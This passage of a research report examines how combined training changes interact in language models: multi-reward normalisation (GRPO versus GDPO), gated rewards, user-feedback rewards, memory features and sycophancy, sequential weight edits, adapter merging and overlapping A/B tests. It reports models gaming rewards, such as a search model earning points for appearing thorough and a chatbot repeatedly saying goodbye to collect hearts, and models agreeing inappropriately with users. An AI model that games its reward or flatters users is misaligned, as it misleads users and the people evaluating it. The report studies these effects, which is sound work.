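GDPO then subtracts the mean of A_j over the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, which keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Before this step, GDPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 when the second response wins on one reward, and −1.41 and +1.41 when it wins on both.

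GDPO does not recover every distinction. If the two rewards have equal weights and each response passes exactly one of them, the normalised scores cancel and every advantage is zero, as in GRPO. This happens in a three-response case that Liu and colleagues cite as one where GDPO keeps the difference.

GDPO doesn't prevent dilution either. The batch step divides by a standard deviation that grows with the number of rewards, so with equal weights and uncorrelated signals the primary reward's coefficient again falls as 1/√n. GDPO also puts each signal on the same scale first, so a signal with a small range counts as much as one with a large range. In the flattery example, if only flattery varies, GDPO turns both the 1.0 and the 0.4 into the same normalised difference. A single new signal would then cancel the primary reward, and two would reverse it, unless the developer restored the 0.4 as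 a weight. Switching from GRPO to GDPO can therefore change what a mixture rewards even if the signals stay the same.

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen models to call external software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five training runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format with GRPO, compared with 32.8% and 80.7% with GDPO. GDPO's gains were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. When the researchers removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never learned the format, scoring 0%.

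The second experiment used mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The hardest test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

| Model | AIME result | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
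| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Answers over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. But under both methods, all three became less accurate on AIME than before training, even though one of the two reward signals rewarded correct answers. On most of the easier tests, accuracy held steady or improved. AIME has only 30 questions a year and these figures appear to come from one training run per model, so the smaller differences could be noise, though the drops of 5 to 9 points under GRPO look more serious.

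A third experiment, on programming problems, comes closest to a company adding a signal to a mixture it already uses. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one reward for passing tests and one for length, then repeated the training with a third reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, the third reward cut the share of faulty programs on all four test sets, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the pass rate also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Under GRPO, the pass rate rose on three of the four sets, but so did the share of overlong answers. A team that looked only at program errors would have called the new signal a clear success under either method. Dilution would cause losses like these on the other measures, but most of the losses are small and no model was trained on the third reward alone, so the experiment can't show an interaction.

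### Why lowering a weight may not be enough

Lowering the weight of a new signal that had taken over worked poorly in the mathematics experiment. The models learned to satisfy the length reward within about 100 training steps, while their correctness scores dropped. Liu and colleagues then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Cutting it to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Overlong answers clearly increased only at 0.25. They conclude that a model often pursues the easier reward regardless of its weight. This is slightly too strong given the result at 0.25, but halving the weight came nowhere near halving the reward's effect.

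One possible reason is that GDPO normalises each reward separately, so each length violation counts for more once violations become rare, which offsets the lower length weight. Suppose 15 of 16 responses stay within the limit and one does not. The long response gets a normalised length score of −3.75. If half the responses are correct, a correct one gets a normalised correctness score of only about +0.97. A long correct response therefore has an advantage of about −0.9 at a length weight of 0.5, while at 0.25 the two scores almost exactly cancel. Separate normalisation doesn't explain the similar result under GRPO, which normalises only the total.

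Liu and colleagues had more success with a gate, which pays one reward only when another passes a threshold t:

r_k counts in full if r_l ≥ t, and counts as 0 otherwise

The researchers gated the length reward so that a response earned it only if its answer was correct. With the gate, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Only the 57.7% beat the model's score before training, which was 55.4%. The gate also led to more overlong answers, 12.3% instead of 0.2% under GDPO. With the gate, changing the weight of the length reward had a more predictable effect.

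In the flattery example, a gate would let the three new signals reward only answers that were not flattering, so no number of such signals could outweigh the primary reward's penalty. But someone would first have to build a reliable test for flattery. A gated signal's effect also depends by design on the signal that controls the gate, so a team cannot test it without that other signal.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a safeguard can do harm when it is added to the reward as another term. The researchers trained an image generator on a reward learned from about five million human votes, along with rewards for following the prompt. An AI judge preferred the trained model's images to the original model's 64.2% of the time. But training had also introduced flaws, such as garbled text, so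 the researchers built detectors for them. The win rate was only 52.6% when they added the detectors' verdicts as a further reward, compared with 63.5% when they used the detectors as a veto.

The veto cancels any positive reward from the human-preference signal when a detector finds a fault, and it gives no reward for avoiding faults. Ban and colleagues argue that it works better than the additive version because the model cannot earn reward just by satisfying the detectors. Dilution may also have contributed to the difference, since the additive version gave the mixture another signal with a weight of 1. A second AI judge ranked the veto above the additive version by a similar margin. Each result comes from a single random seed, but the gap is large and also appeared when a different reward replaced the human-preference one.

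### A contrary result from smaller runs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few processors, reports much worse results with separate normalisation. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. The reward had five parts: answer correctness, use of the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

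Verma first added the five parts together. At step 500, the model answered about 26.8% of held-out questions correctly. By step 1,000, accuracy had fallen to 19.9%, even though the training score had climbed to about 0.50, because the model was collecting points for appearing to research carefully. Verma then multiplied the other four parts by a gate, f × σ(f), where f is the correctness score from 0 to 1 and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a fully correct one. The gate stopped the decline in accuracy, and Verma used it in the best version of the model.

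Next, Verma tried four variants that normalised each part of the reward separately, and none beat the gated sum. One failed to improve on it, one crashed, one ran out of memory after about 213 steps, and the last had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma blames this partly on correlation between the parts. A model that searches thoroughly finds better evidence but also incurs more penalties, so the separate advantages partly cancelled. Verma also blames the correctness signal becoming too weak among the others.

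The second explanation is consistent with the arithmetic. With five uncorrelated signals at equal weight, correctness has a coefficient of 0.45, compared with 0.71 in the two-reward experiments by Liu and colleagues. Separate normalisation would also have enlarged any penalty that had been small in the original sum. Correlation is less convincing as a general explanation, because length and correctness also conflicted in the mathematics experiment, and GDPO still helped there. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) also report in *BalCapRL* that separate normalisation beat GRPO when they trained models to caption images with three rewards. Two of those rewards were for accuracy and completeness, which can easily conflict.

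Verma says that this "GDPO" was the book's own variant, not NVIDIA's. The chapter on it does not mention the final normalisation over the batch, and Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without that step. Two of Verma's four variants also ended in a crash or a memory error, which is little evidence about the idea itself. These four troubled runs do not refute a method that did better across several models and tasks. But a chat model's reward mixture probably looks more like Verma's, with many overlapping signals, than like a pair of clean pass-or-fail tests, and nobody seems to have shown that GDPO works well on that kind of mixture.

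The evidence for gating is more consistent, because gating helped in both sets of experiments. But it only works if the model can sometimes earn the main reward. Verma notes that if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the model learns nothing from the other signals. Training on correctness alone did not work either, because that run collapsed by about step 600.

### What user feedback adds to a mixture

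The closest published experiment to OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart. Users did this for only about 0.1% of responses. The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and the weight on the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

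In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the model with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the model with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Its tone became more positive and bubbly. But in offline evaluations, the helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and safety also got somewhat worse. Tripling the weight roughly quadrupled the loss of helpfulness, so scaling up the first result in proportion would have underestimated the second.

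The models also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of responses with that word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. Han and colleagues suggest gating the heart reward so that it applies only when the helpfulness score is high, but they left this for future work.

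The three versions differed only in one weight, so the experiment isolates the effect of a single reward signal. Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and a cheerful model does not necessarily agree with false claims. They did find, however, that the heart reward was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones. They also found that users who gave more hearts or thumbs-up on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. If that holds elsewhere, retention is not an independent check on a model trained on ratings.

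Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide more direct evidence about agreement, some of which makes human feedback look less harmful. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer by 14.2 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. Much of the apparent taste for flattery is therefore a reasonable preference for answers that agree with a user who is right. Training on such data could still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

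The researchers also tested how a reward can encourage agreement even when nobody designed it to. They had an AI model write grading rules for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy in its instructions. Some of the rules still rewarded agreement; the one for supportiveness, for example, favoured responses that validated the user's views. The researchers then used GRPO to train a small Llama model on the rules for 20 qualities, one at a time, and trained a matching model on the opposite of each quality.

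After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a model trained on neutral rules. The model trained to show the quality had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and the average gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. But the researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When the researchers chose 20 others at random, some increased sycophancy and some reduced it.

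A separate test could easily miss a 2-point rise over the neutral model. Each model answered 3,328 prompts, so the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 1.2 points if their answers were independent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained each model on only one quality, so their results don't show whether the effects of several qualities would add up, cancel out or push the mixture past a threshold.

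## Combining memory features and successive changes to model weights

A reward signal changes a model's weights during training, whereas a memory feature changes only the model's input. Software picks out details from a user's earlier conversations, stores them as short notes, and adds them to the prompt when the user comes back. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put these notes in the system prompt at the start of each conversation.

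A model's answer depends on both its weights and its prompt, so a model tested without memory may behave differently for users who have memory turned on. Suppose a new reward signal trains a model to adapt its answers to any information it has about the user. In a test without memory, the model has almost no such information, so the new signal looks harmless. The memory feature may also have looked harmless when its team tested it on the old weights. The harm would appear only when the new weights and the memory feature ran together.

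### Memory affects some models far more than others

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini, making 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum in which the forum's users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

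Each model gave advice with no context, with a participant's full conversation history, and with a memory profile distilled from that history. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
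| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Memory made a large difference to some models and no detectable difference to others, which suggests that the model and the memory feature interact. For example, without memory, replacing GPT-4.1 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowers the sycophancy rate by 43 points, from 73% to 30%. With memory, it lowers the rate by only about 14 points, from 89% to 75%.

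Part of that difference comes from the scale, because a model that starts at 73% has little room to get worse. In log-odds, the memory profile adds about 1.1 for GPT-4.1 Mini, 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models differ less than they do in percentage points. But no change of scale can explain the contrast between Gemini and GPT-5.1. Gemini was less sycophantic than GPT-5.1 without memory and rose to about 75% with it. GPT-5.1 would have had to rise by more than 30 points to remain the more sycophantic model, and with over 1,000 answers, that rise would almost certainly have been significant. A developer who compared the two models' sycophancy without memory would therefore have picked the worse one for users with memory on.

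This does not yet show what happens in an update. Jain and colleagues analysed each model separately and did not test whether the differences between models were significant. The models also differ in nearly everything, so the results can't show which part of a model's training makes it respond to memory. A company releasing an update needs to compare two versions of the same model, which are usually much more alike than Gemini and GPT-5.1, but the study includes no such pair.

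The memory condition itself combined two changes, adding both the profile and an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction may matter more than the information about the user. They had to build the profiles with a simple method from an earlier paper, because companies do not offer their memory features to outside developers.

In a second test, participants rated how closely political explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini reflected their own views. Conversation history made no significant difference on average, but the explanations came closer to a participant's views when the model had guessed those views accurately. Testers using an account with a short or generic history could easily miss this effect.

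The models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment also varied widely. The rise with a matching user profile averaged about 7 points but ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had little effect, so the extra text in the prompt does not by itself explain the rise.

The same experiment combined two kinds of memory, a profile and a long record of earlier conversation. The profile alone raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points, and a conversation that matched the user raised it by about 1.7. Together they raised it by only 3.5 points, compared with a sum of 8.7, so the interaction is about −5 points. Adding the conversation made the profile less harmful. Distance probably explains part of this, because the conversation put 32,000 tokens between the profile and the question. Unrelated science and mathematics text of the same length also reduced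 the profile's effect, from 7.0 points to 3.9.

### What the memory system keeps

The design of the memory feature can matter as much as the choice of model. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with simply giving the model the earlier conversation. Its benchmark, MIST, has 598 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and moral decisions. For each question, one AI model played a user with a mistaken belief and another played an assistant that politely corrected it.

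The model under test then answered the question with no context, with the whole conversation, or with notes that a memory system had extracted from the conversation. Bensal and colleagues took the questions the model had answered correctly without context and counted how often it switched to the answer favoured by the user's mistake. The table gives the results for the moral questions.

| Model | Chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
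|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

The effect was much smaller on the science and medical questions. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.5% with chat history to between 2.8% and 4.3% with memory, and MiniMax 2.5 did slightly better with MemOS than with chat history. On the moral questions, even a test with full conversation histories would have been very misleading about how these models behave with memory. Sonnet 4.6 was by far the least sycophantic model with chat history, but with Mem0 it was no better than GPT-5.2.

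This is probably because the notes keep the user's opinion but leave out the assistant's correction. Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens, for a moral question. When the simulated user admitted the mistake during the conversation, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. It fell from 41.0% to 20.3% when the researchers made Mem0 process the assistant's messages as well as the user's. A summary that preserved both sides of the conversation reduced it to 12.8%, and the model also did slightly better on a separate test of recall.

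Memory also helped when the user had been right. With notes from Mem0 or MemOS, the tested model corrected its answers to about 87% of the moral questions it had first got wrong, compared with 72% when it had the conversation itself instead. The notes seem to give the user's view more weight whether or not it is correct, so a memory team that tested only with accurate information would have seen an improvement.

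Bensal and colleagues also separated the notes from the prompt that introduces them, which Jain and colleagues had not done. The four sycophancy rates on the moral questions were as follows.

| Text given to the model | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Using notes instead of the conversation raised the rate by 15.1 points with the minimal prompt, and using the memory prompt with the conversation raised it by 8.8 points. The notes did more harm than the memory prompt, contrary to what Jain and colleagues suspected about their own experiment. If the effects added up, the two changes together would give a rate of 36.5%. The actual rate was 31.2%, an interaction of −5.3 points. The rates have no error ranges, and other results on the moral questions varied by a point or two between runs, so chance could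 account for some of the interaction.

### How far the stress tests can be trusted

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models with an average of ten memories in the system prompt. In 200 of the 500 test cases, the memories contained a belief or trait that should not have affected the answer. The median model failed about 97% of these cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 59%, while GPT-4o failed 88%.

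These figures are a poor guide to how often users meet the problem, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find memories and questions that made models fail. They also gave each model three attempts and counted a failure if any attempt was bad. If every case were equally risky, a model that gave a bad answer 69% of the time would fail 97% of cases under this rule. Turning memory off substantially reduced the failures, which is better evidence than the headline rate that memory contributed to them.

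*PersistBench* also contains 100 cases in which the model should use its memories, and they show why a company can't simply suppress memory. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model only the memories that closely resembled the user's question. The strictest version of this filter cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but it raised the rate of failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. When a second model chose the relevant memories instead, sycophancy barely changed.

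*OP-Bench* (2026), another memory benchmark, also found that models gave more deferential answers with memory on, and that more sophisticated memory systems tended to personalise answers more often when they shouldn't. The MIST results don't fit that pattern neatly, since Mem0 supplied the least text and did the most harm.

None of these studies tested ChatGPT's memory feature, so they can't show whether OpenAI was right to play down memory's role in the April incident. But they give developers good reason to test new weights with the memory system that users will have. Engineers can switch memory on and off without retraining the model, so this is one of the easiest combinations to check.

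### Applying one weight change after another

When two changes both alter a model's weights, the second acts on weights that the first has already changed. The result can depend on the order, so there may be two different scores for a model with both changes. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, made an early systematic study of this problem. They tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change, mostly on Llama 3 8B, a small open model:

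- Knowledge editing replaces particular facts that a model has learned, such as an outdated answer.
- Unlearning tries to remove knowledge, in this case hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security.
- Compression makes a model cheaper to run, by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or storing them with fewer bits (quantization).

They used two measures. Let K_AB be the score on some outcome after applying A and then B, and K_BA the score after applying them the other way round, where 1 is a perfect score. For fixed settings,

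Order-free error = 1 − max(K_AB, K_BA)

Order sensitivity = |K_AB − K_BA|

The first measures how far the better order falls short of perfection, and the second measures how much the order matters. (The paper's printed formula for the first uses a minimum instead of the maximum used here, but the paper's description and results fit the maximum.) If a method has an adjustable strength, the researchers can also compute both measures over a range of settings.

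Neither measure includes the score with only one change, so neither captures the interaction defined earlier. An editing method that succeeds 80% of the time on its own will have an order-free error of about 0.2 even if nothing interferes with it. A low error shows that the combination works, but a high error could come from one of the changes alone.

The two measures together give the score in each order. The table gives these scores for edit success, the share of edits that the final model reproduces. GPTQ and AWQ are quantization methods, applied here at 4 bits. Gradient difference and RMU are unlearning methods.

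| Editing method | Combined with | Edit success in the better order | Edit success in the worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | AWQ | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| LoRA | GPTQ | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning | Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning | RMU | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Kolbeinsson and colleagues found no single order of changes that was best in every case. Pruning a model before editing it generally worked better than the reverse. Editing worked better before quantization with GPTQ but after quantization with AWQ. Unlearning usually worked better before compression. The results also depended heavily on the choice of method, so a team can't conclude much from knowing only that editing and quantization combined well in someone else's model.

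Many of these conflicts did not show up in scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. In the better order, fine-tuned edits combined with either AWQ or GPTQ left the model with 59% accuracy on MMLU, but 99% of the edits succeeded with AWQ and only 79% with GPTQ. MMLU scores did reflect some conflicts, differing by 14 to 22 points between the two orders when the researchers combined editing with gradient difference. Still, a good MMLU score didn't show that an earlier change had survived. A developer has to repeat the test that justified the earlier change to find out.

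Most of the patterns also appeared in two other small models, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, although the results for editing with compression varied more. These experiments are a poor guide to how large the effects would be in a bundle like OpenAI's. If a company makes several adjustments in one training run, the changes may have no order. Order still matters between stages of post-training, between successive updates, and when a company compresses the finished model. If the company compresses the model after the last evaluation, users get weights that nobody has tested.

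### Merging adapters that were trained separately

Developers can also train changes in parallel and add them together afterwards. The usual tool is LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. If W is the original weights and ΔA and ΔB are the changes made by two adapters, the simplest merged model has the weights

W + ΔA + ΔB

The weight changes add exactly, but their effects on the model's behaviour may not, because a language model is not a linear function of its weights. Each team trained its adapter to work with W, without the other team's changes.

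*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) measured the effect of merging four adapters that had passed an audit, using Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on the programming test HumanEval. Accuracy on MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, barely changed, going from 15.4% to 14.2%. A team relying on MATH-500 would have seen almost no damage, though the model's accuracy on that test was already so low that it had little room to fall.

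The results depended heavily on the merging method. Some alternatives, including one that halves the strength of the adapters' changes, kept GSM8K accuracy within a standard error of the original model's and preserved more of the programming ability. The paper also shows that a faulty component can be mistaken for interference. When the set of four included a defective adapter, GSM8K accuracy fell by 21.7 points instead of 10.5.

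Even the 10.5-point loss may not all be due to interaction, because it is measured against the original model and some adapters may have lowered the score on their own. A search for each adapter's best strength gave −0.5 for the mathematics adapter, so subtracting half of its changes worked better than adding them. This casts doubt on whether every adapter was helping before the merge, whatever the audit found.

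Merging can also change behaviour that an accuracy test wouldn't measure. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merged adapters can cause a model to reveal reasoning traces, the steps it writes out while working towards an answer. The paper attributes this to conflicts between the adapters in the model's last layers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a merged model may show unsafe behaviour that none of its components showed, and may be easier to jailbreak than a model trained directly. The survey does not estimate how often separately safe models become unsafe when merged.

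Checking the geometry of adapters may help developers find obvious conflicts, but it can't replace testing the merged model. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) tried making the adapters' changes orthogonal, so that they point in unrelated directions and do not directly interfere, for uses such as combining a particular object with a particular visual style. The method kept the changes strictly orthogonal while the model ran, but this alone did not keep their meanings separate in the output.

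None of these experiments combines fresher training data with other changes to a model. The research therefore offers little support for fresher data's connection with sycophancy, which is harder to explain than that of any other item on OpenAI's list.

### Changes that work well together

Many combinations do no harm. In experiments by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, editing and RMU unlearning worked well together in either order. Nearly all the edits succeeded, and in the better order the model answered 28% to 29% of the hazardous questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers suggest this is because edits are fairly targeted and these ones concerned knowledge unrelated to what the model was meant to forget. If that is right, changes to separate areas of knowledge should be safer to combine than changes to something as general as tone.

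Adapters can also work together in much larger numbers. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) presents a method that merges the 20 adapters it judges best suited to each input. About 16% of the chosen pairs pushed the model's internal activity in opposing directions, but performance remained stable across benchmarks, and the paper concludes that destructive interference was not a dominant effect. However, selecting adapters to suit the input probably makes conflicts rarer than they would be among changes chosen by separate teams for separate reasons.

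Verma gives an example from reinforcement learning on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Ordinary GRPO training collapsed on this model, so Verma tried two remedies that act on different parts of the process. GSPO computes the probability ratio in the update for a whole response instead of for each token. JITTER adds noise to the choice of subnetworks to keep the model from relying on only a few of them.

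With both remedies, the model reached 65.3% on held-out mathematics problems, the best validation result among the variants. Verma concludes that the remedies stack constructively. They were compatible, but JITTER alone had reached 65.0%, so there is very little evidence of an additional benefit. By highest reward during training, GSPO alone came first and the combination came fourth out of five. That ranking put the combination at a disadvantage because it used a log that stopped at about step 49 of its 81-step run.

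Remedies like these can also have a large negative interaction without doing any harm. Suppose a model scores 5% with neither remedy, 65% with either one and 65% with both. The formula gives 65 − 65 − 65 + 5 = −60 points, because the first remedy has already fixed everything the second could fix. A release team therefore has to look at the combined score as well as the interaction.

A rule meant to stop bad runs ended Verma's combined run at around step 50 because of low entropy, meaning the model's choices had little variety. Validation accuracy was 58.6% and still rising at that point, and it gained almost 7 more points after Verma resumed the run. Low entropy is often a sign of collapse, but in this run only the results on held-out problems showed that the model was still improving.

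## What overlapping A/B tests show about how often changes interact

The experiments in the previous section cannot show how often ordinary changes interact, because researchers chose which combinations to study. Technology companies have far more data on this because they run hundreds of A/B tests at a time on the same users, and each pair of overlapping tests can show whether two changes interact. Microsoft found almost no interactions in such data. Other companies have found more, and changes to a model's training differ from most website changes in ways that make interactions more likely.

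### Why each user is in many tests

A company could avoid overlaps by giving each test its own users. But a test needs many users to detect a small effect, so even a very large product soon runs out of them. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, could run only about 100 tests at once this way, according to *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery* (Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley, MIS Quarterly).

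Large companies therefore put each user in many tests. At the e-commerce company that Abbasi and colleagues studied, 58% of visits included at least four new versions from tests other than the one being analyzed, although the average visit lasted only a few minutes.

The testing software assigns users to the old or new version independently in each test. Two tests with even splits therefore produce four groups of about the same size: users with neither change, users with only the first, users with only the second, and users with both. The interaction formula uses the scores from these four groups.

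An ordinary A/B report compares everyone who got the new version in one test with everyone who got the old version, whatever they saw in the other tests, without separating them into the four groups. *How To Run Many Tests At Once* (Vermeer, 2023) gives an example in which this works.

| | Old version in test 1 | New version in test 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version in test 2 | 0 | +5% |
| New version in test 2 | +10% | +15% |

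Users with the old version in test 1 average +5%, because half of them have the new version in test 2. Users with the new version in test 1 average +10%. The 5-point difference is the correct effect of the first change. The second change cancels out because it is equally common in both groups.

When two changes interact, the ordinary result of testing one of them averages its effects with and without the other. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* describes one test that changes an advertisement's text from black to red and another that changes its background from grey to red. Either change alone might attract attention, but together they make the text invisible. Suppose the original advertisement gets 100 clicks, the version with either change alone gets 110, and the version with both gets none. Red text then gains 10 clicks on a grey background and loses 110 on a red one, so its ordinary result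 is a loss of 50 clicks, which is not its effect on either background.

In general, if a change has effect a on its own, a share q of users has the other change, and the interaction is I, the ordinary result is

a + q × I

With even splits, the two tests measure a + I/2 and b + I/2, which add up to a + b + I, the effect of launching both changes. In the advertising example, the two measured losses of 50 clicks add up to the loss of 100. Adding the results of overlapping tests can therefore predict a bundle's effect correctly even when the changes interact, provided that the splits are even and every user can see both changes. A developer who tests each model change only against the old release measures a and b, and their sum leaves out I.

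### Microsoft's search for interactions

Microsoft's study, published by October 2023, covered four major products, each running hundreds of tests a day on millions of users. The product group let all its tests overlap freely. For each product, Microsoft picked one day and examined every pair of tests running that day. For each pair and each metric, it compared one change's effect on users who had the old version in the other test with its effect on users who had the new version. A chi-square test then gave a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the changes did not interact.

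This produced hundreds of thousands of p-values, so thousands would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Microsoft therefore looked at their overall distribution. Without any interactions, 5% should fall below 0.05, 0.1% below 0.001, and so on. The p-values for all four products came very close to this pattern.

Microsoft then used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which corrects for the number of comparisons, to look for p-values too small to attribute to chance. There were none in three of the four products. In the fourth, the procedure flagged 0.002% of the comparisons. Staff checked these by hand and found no case where a change significantly helped one group and significantly harmed the other.

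Microsoft acknowledges that it may have lacked the statistical power to detect other interactions. For example, if a change had an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in the other, the difference could easily go unnoticed among the small p-values that arise by chance. Microsoft argues that this rarely matters, since it runs most of its tests only to decide whether to ship a feature.

The search could have missed much larger interactions than that. With 300,000 comparisons and only a handful of discoveries, a p-value would have to be around one in a million to be significant at the usual 5% level. The standard error of an interaction is also twice that of an ordinary effect when the splits are even. To be detected, an interaction would therefore have to be about five times as large as the smallest effect that would be significant in an ordinary test.

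The distribution of the p-values is better evidence that interactions are rare. Suppose a tenth of the comparisons had involved interactions just large enough to produce a p-value below 0.05 half the time. About 9.5% of all p-values would then have been below 0.05, and Microsoft would probably have noticed. Moderate interactions cannot have been common in these products, though small ones could have been. The figure of 1 in 50,000 also counts each metric separately for each pair of changes, so two changes that interact badly on one metric out of a hundred still contribute 99 comparisons with no interaction.

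### Companies that found more interactions

Abbasi and colleagues found interactions far more often. They started with 27 tests that managers at the e-commerce company considered important. For each, they examined the 50 other tests whose new versions appeared most often in the same visits. They measured whether each visit ended in a purchase. The data covered four months, nearly 1.8 billion visits and more than 50 million users.

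They used a method called double machine learning to estimate what each change would do if users saw none of the other new versions. One model predicts whether a visit will end in a purchase, based on the user's characteristics and the other new versions in the visit. A second model uses the same information to predict whether the user has the new version being studied. The method then measures how closely the two models' errors are related and how that relationship varies with each of the other changes.

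On average, 21.4% of the 50 other changes interacted significantly with the change under study, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In 71% of the tests, the adjusted effect differed significantly from the ordinary result, which usually looked better. In 68% of the tests, the ordinary result was positive but the adjusted effect was negative or indistinguishable from zero. The opposite happened in 14%.

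These figures are less alarming than they look, because Abbasi and colleagues mention no correction for multiple comparisons, and with so many visits even a tiny interaction can be statistically significant. They also examined only the most overlapping tests at a single company, whereas Microsoft examined every pair.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the analysis used the new versions that users encountered during a visit, which depend partly on what the users did. Someone who reaches the checkout page will encounter the changes being tested there, and is also more likely to buy something. Some of the apparent interactions may therefore reflect differences between shoppers. In a simulation by Abbasi and colleagues, the ordinary and adjusted results diverged only when the researchers made the other changes correlate with the one under study. Independent assignment should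 prevent such a correlation.

Even when the adjusted effects are correct, they estimate what a change would do without the others, which is not what most companies want to know. A company about to launch several of those other changes may learn more from the ordinary average. Abbasi and colleagues are mainly concerned about academics who use such tests to support general theories, and they accept that the distortion may make little difference to companies' decisions.

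*Deep-Learning-Based Causal Inference for Large-Scale Combinatorial Experiments*, by Ye, Zhang and colleagues, uses cleaner data because a video platform tested every combination of three changes on millions of users. *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025), which reuses the data, describes the changes as major adjustments to the recommendation algorithm on three of the platform's main pages. The goal was to get users to spend more time on the platform.

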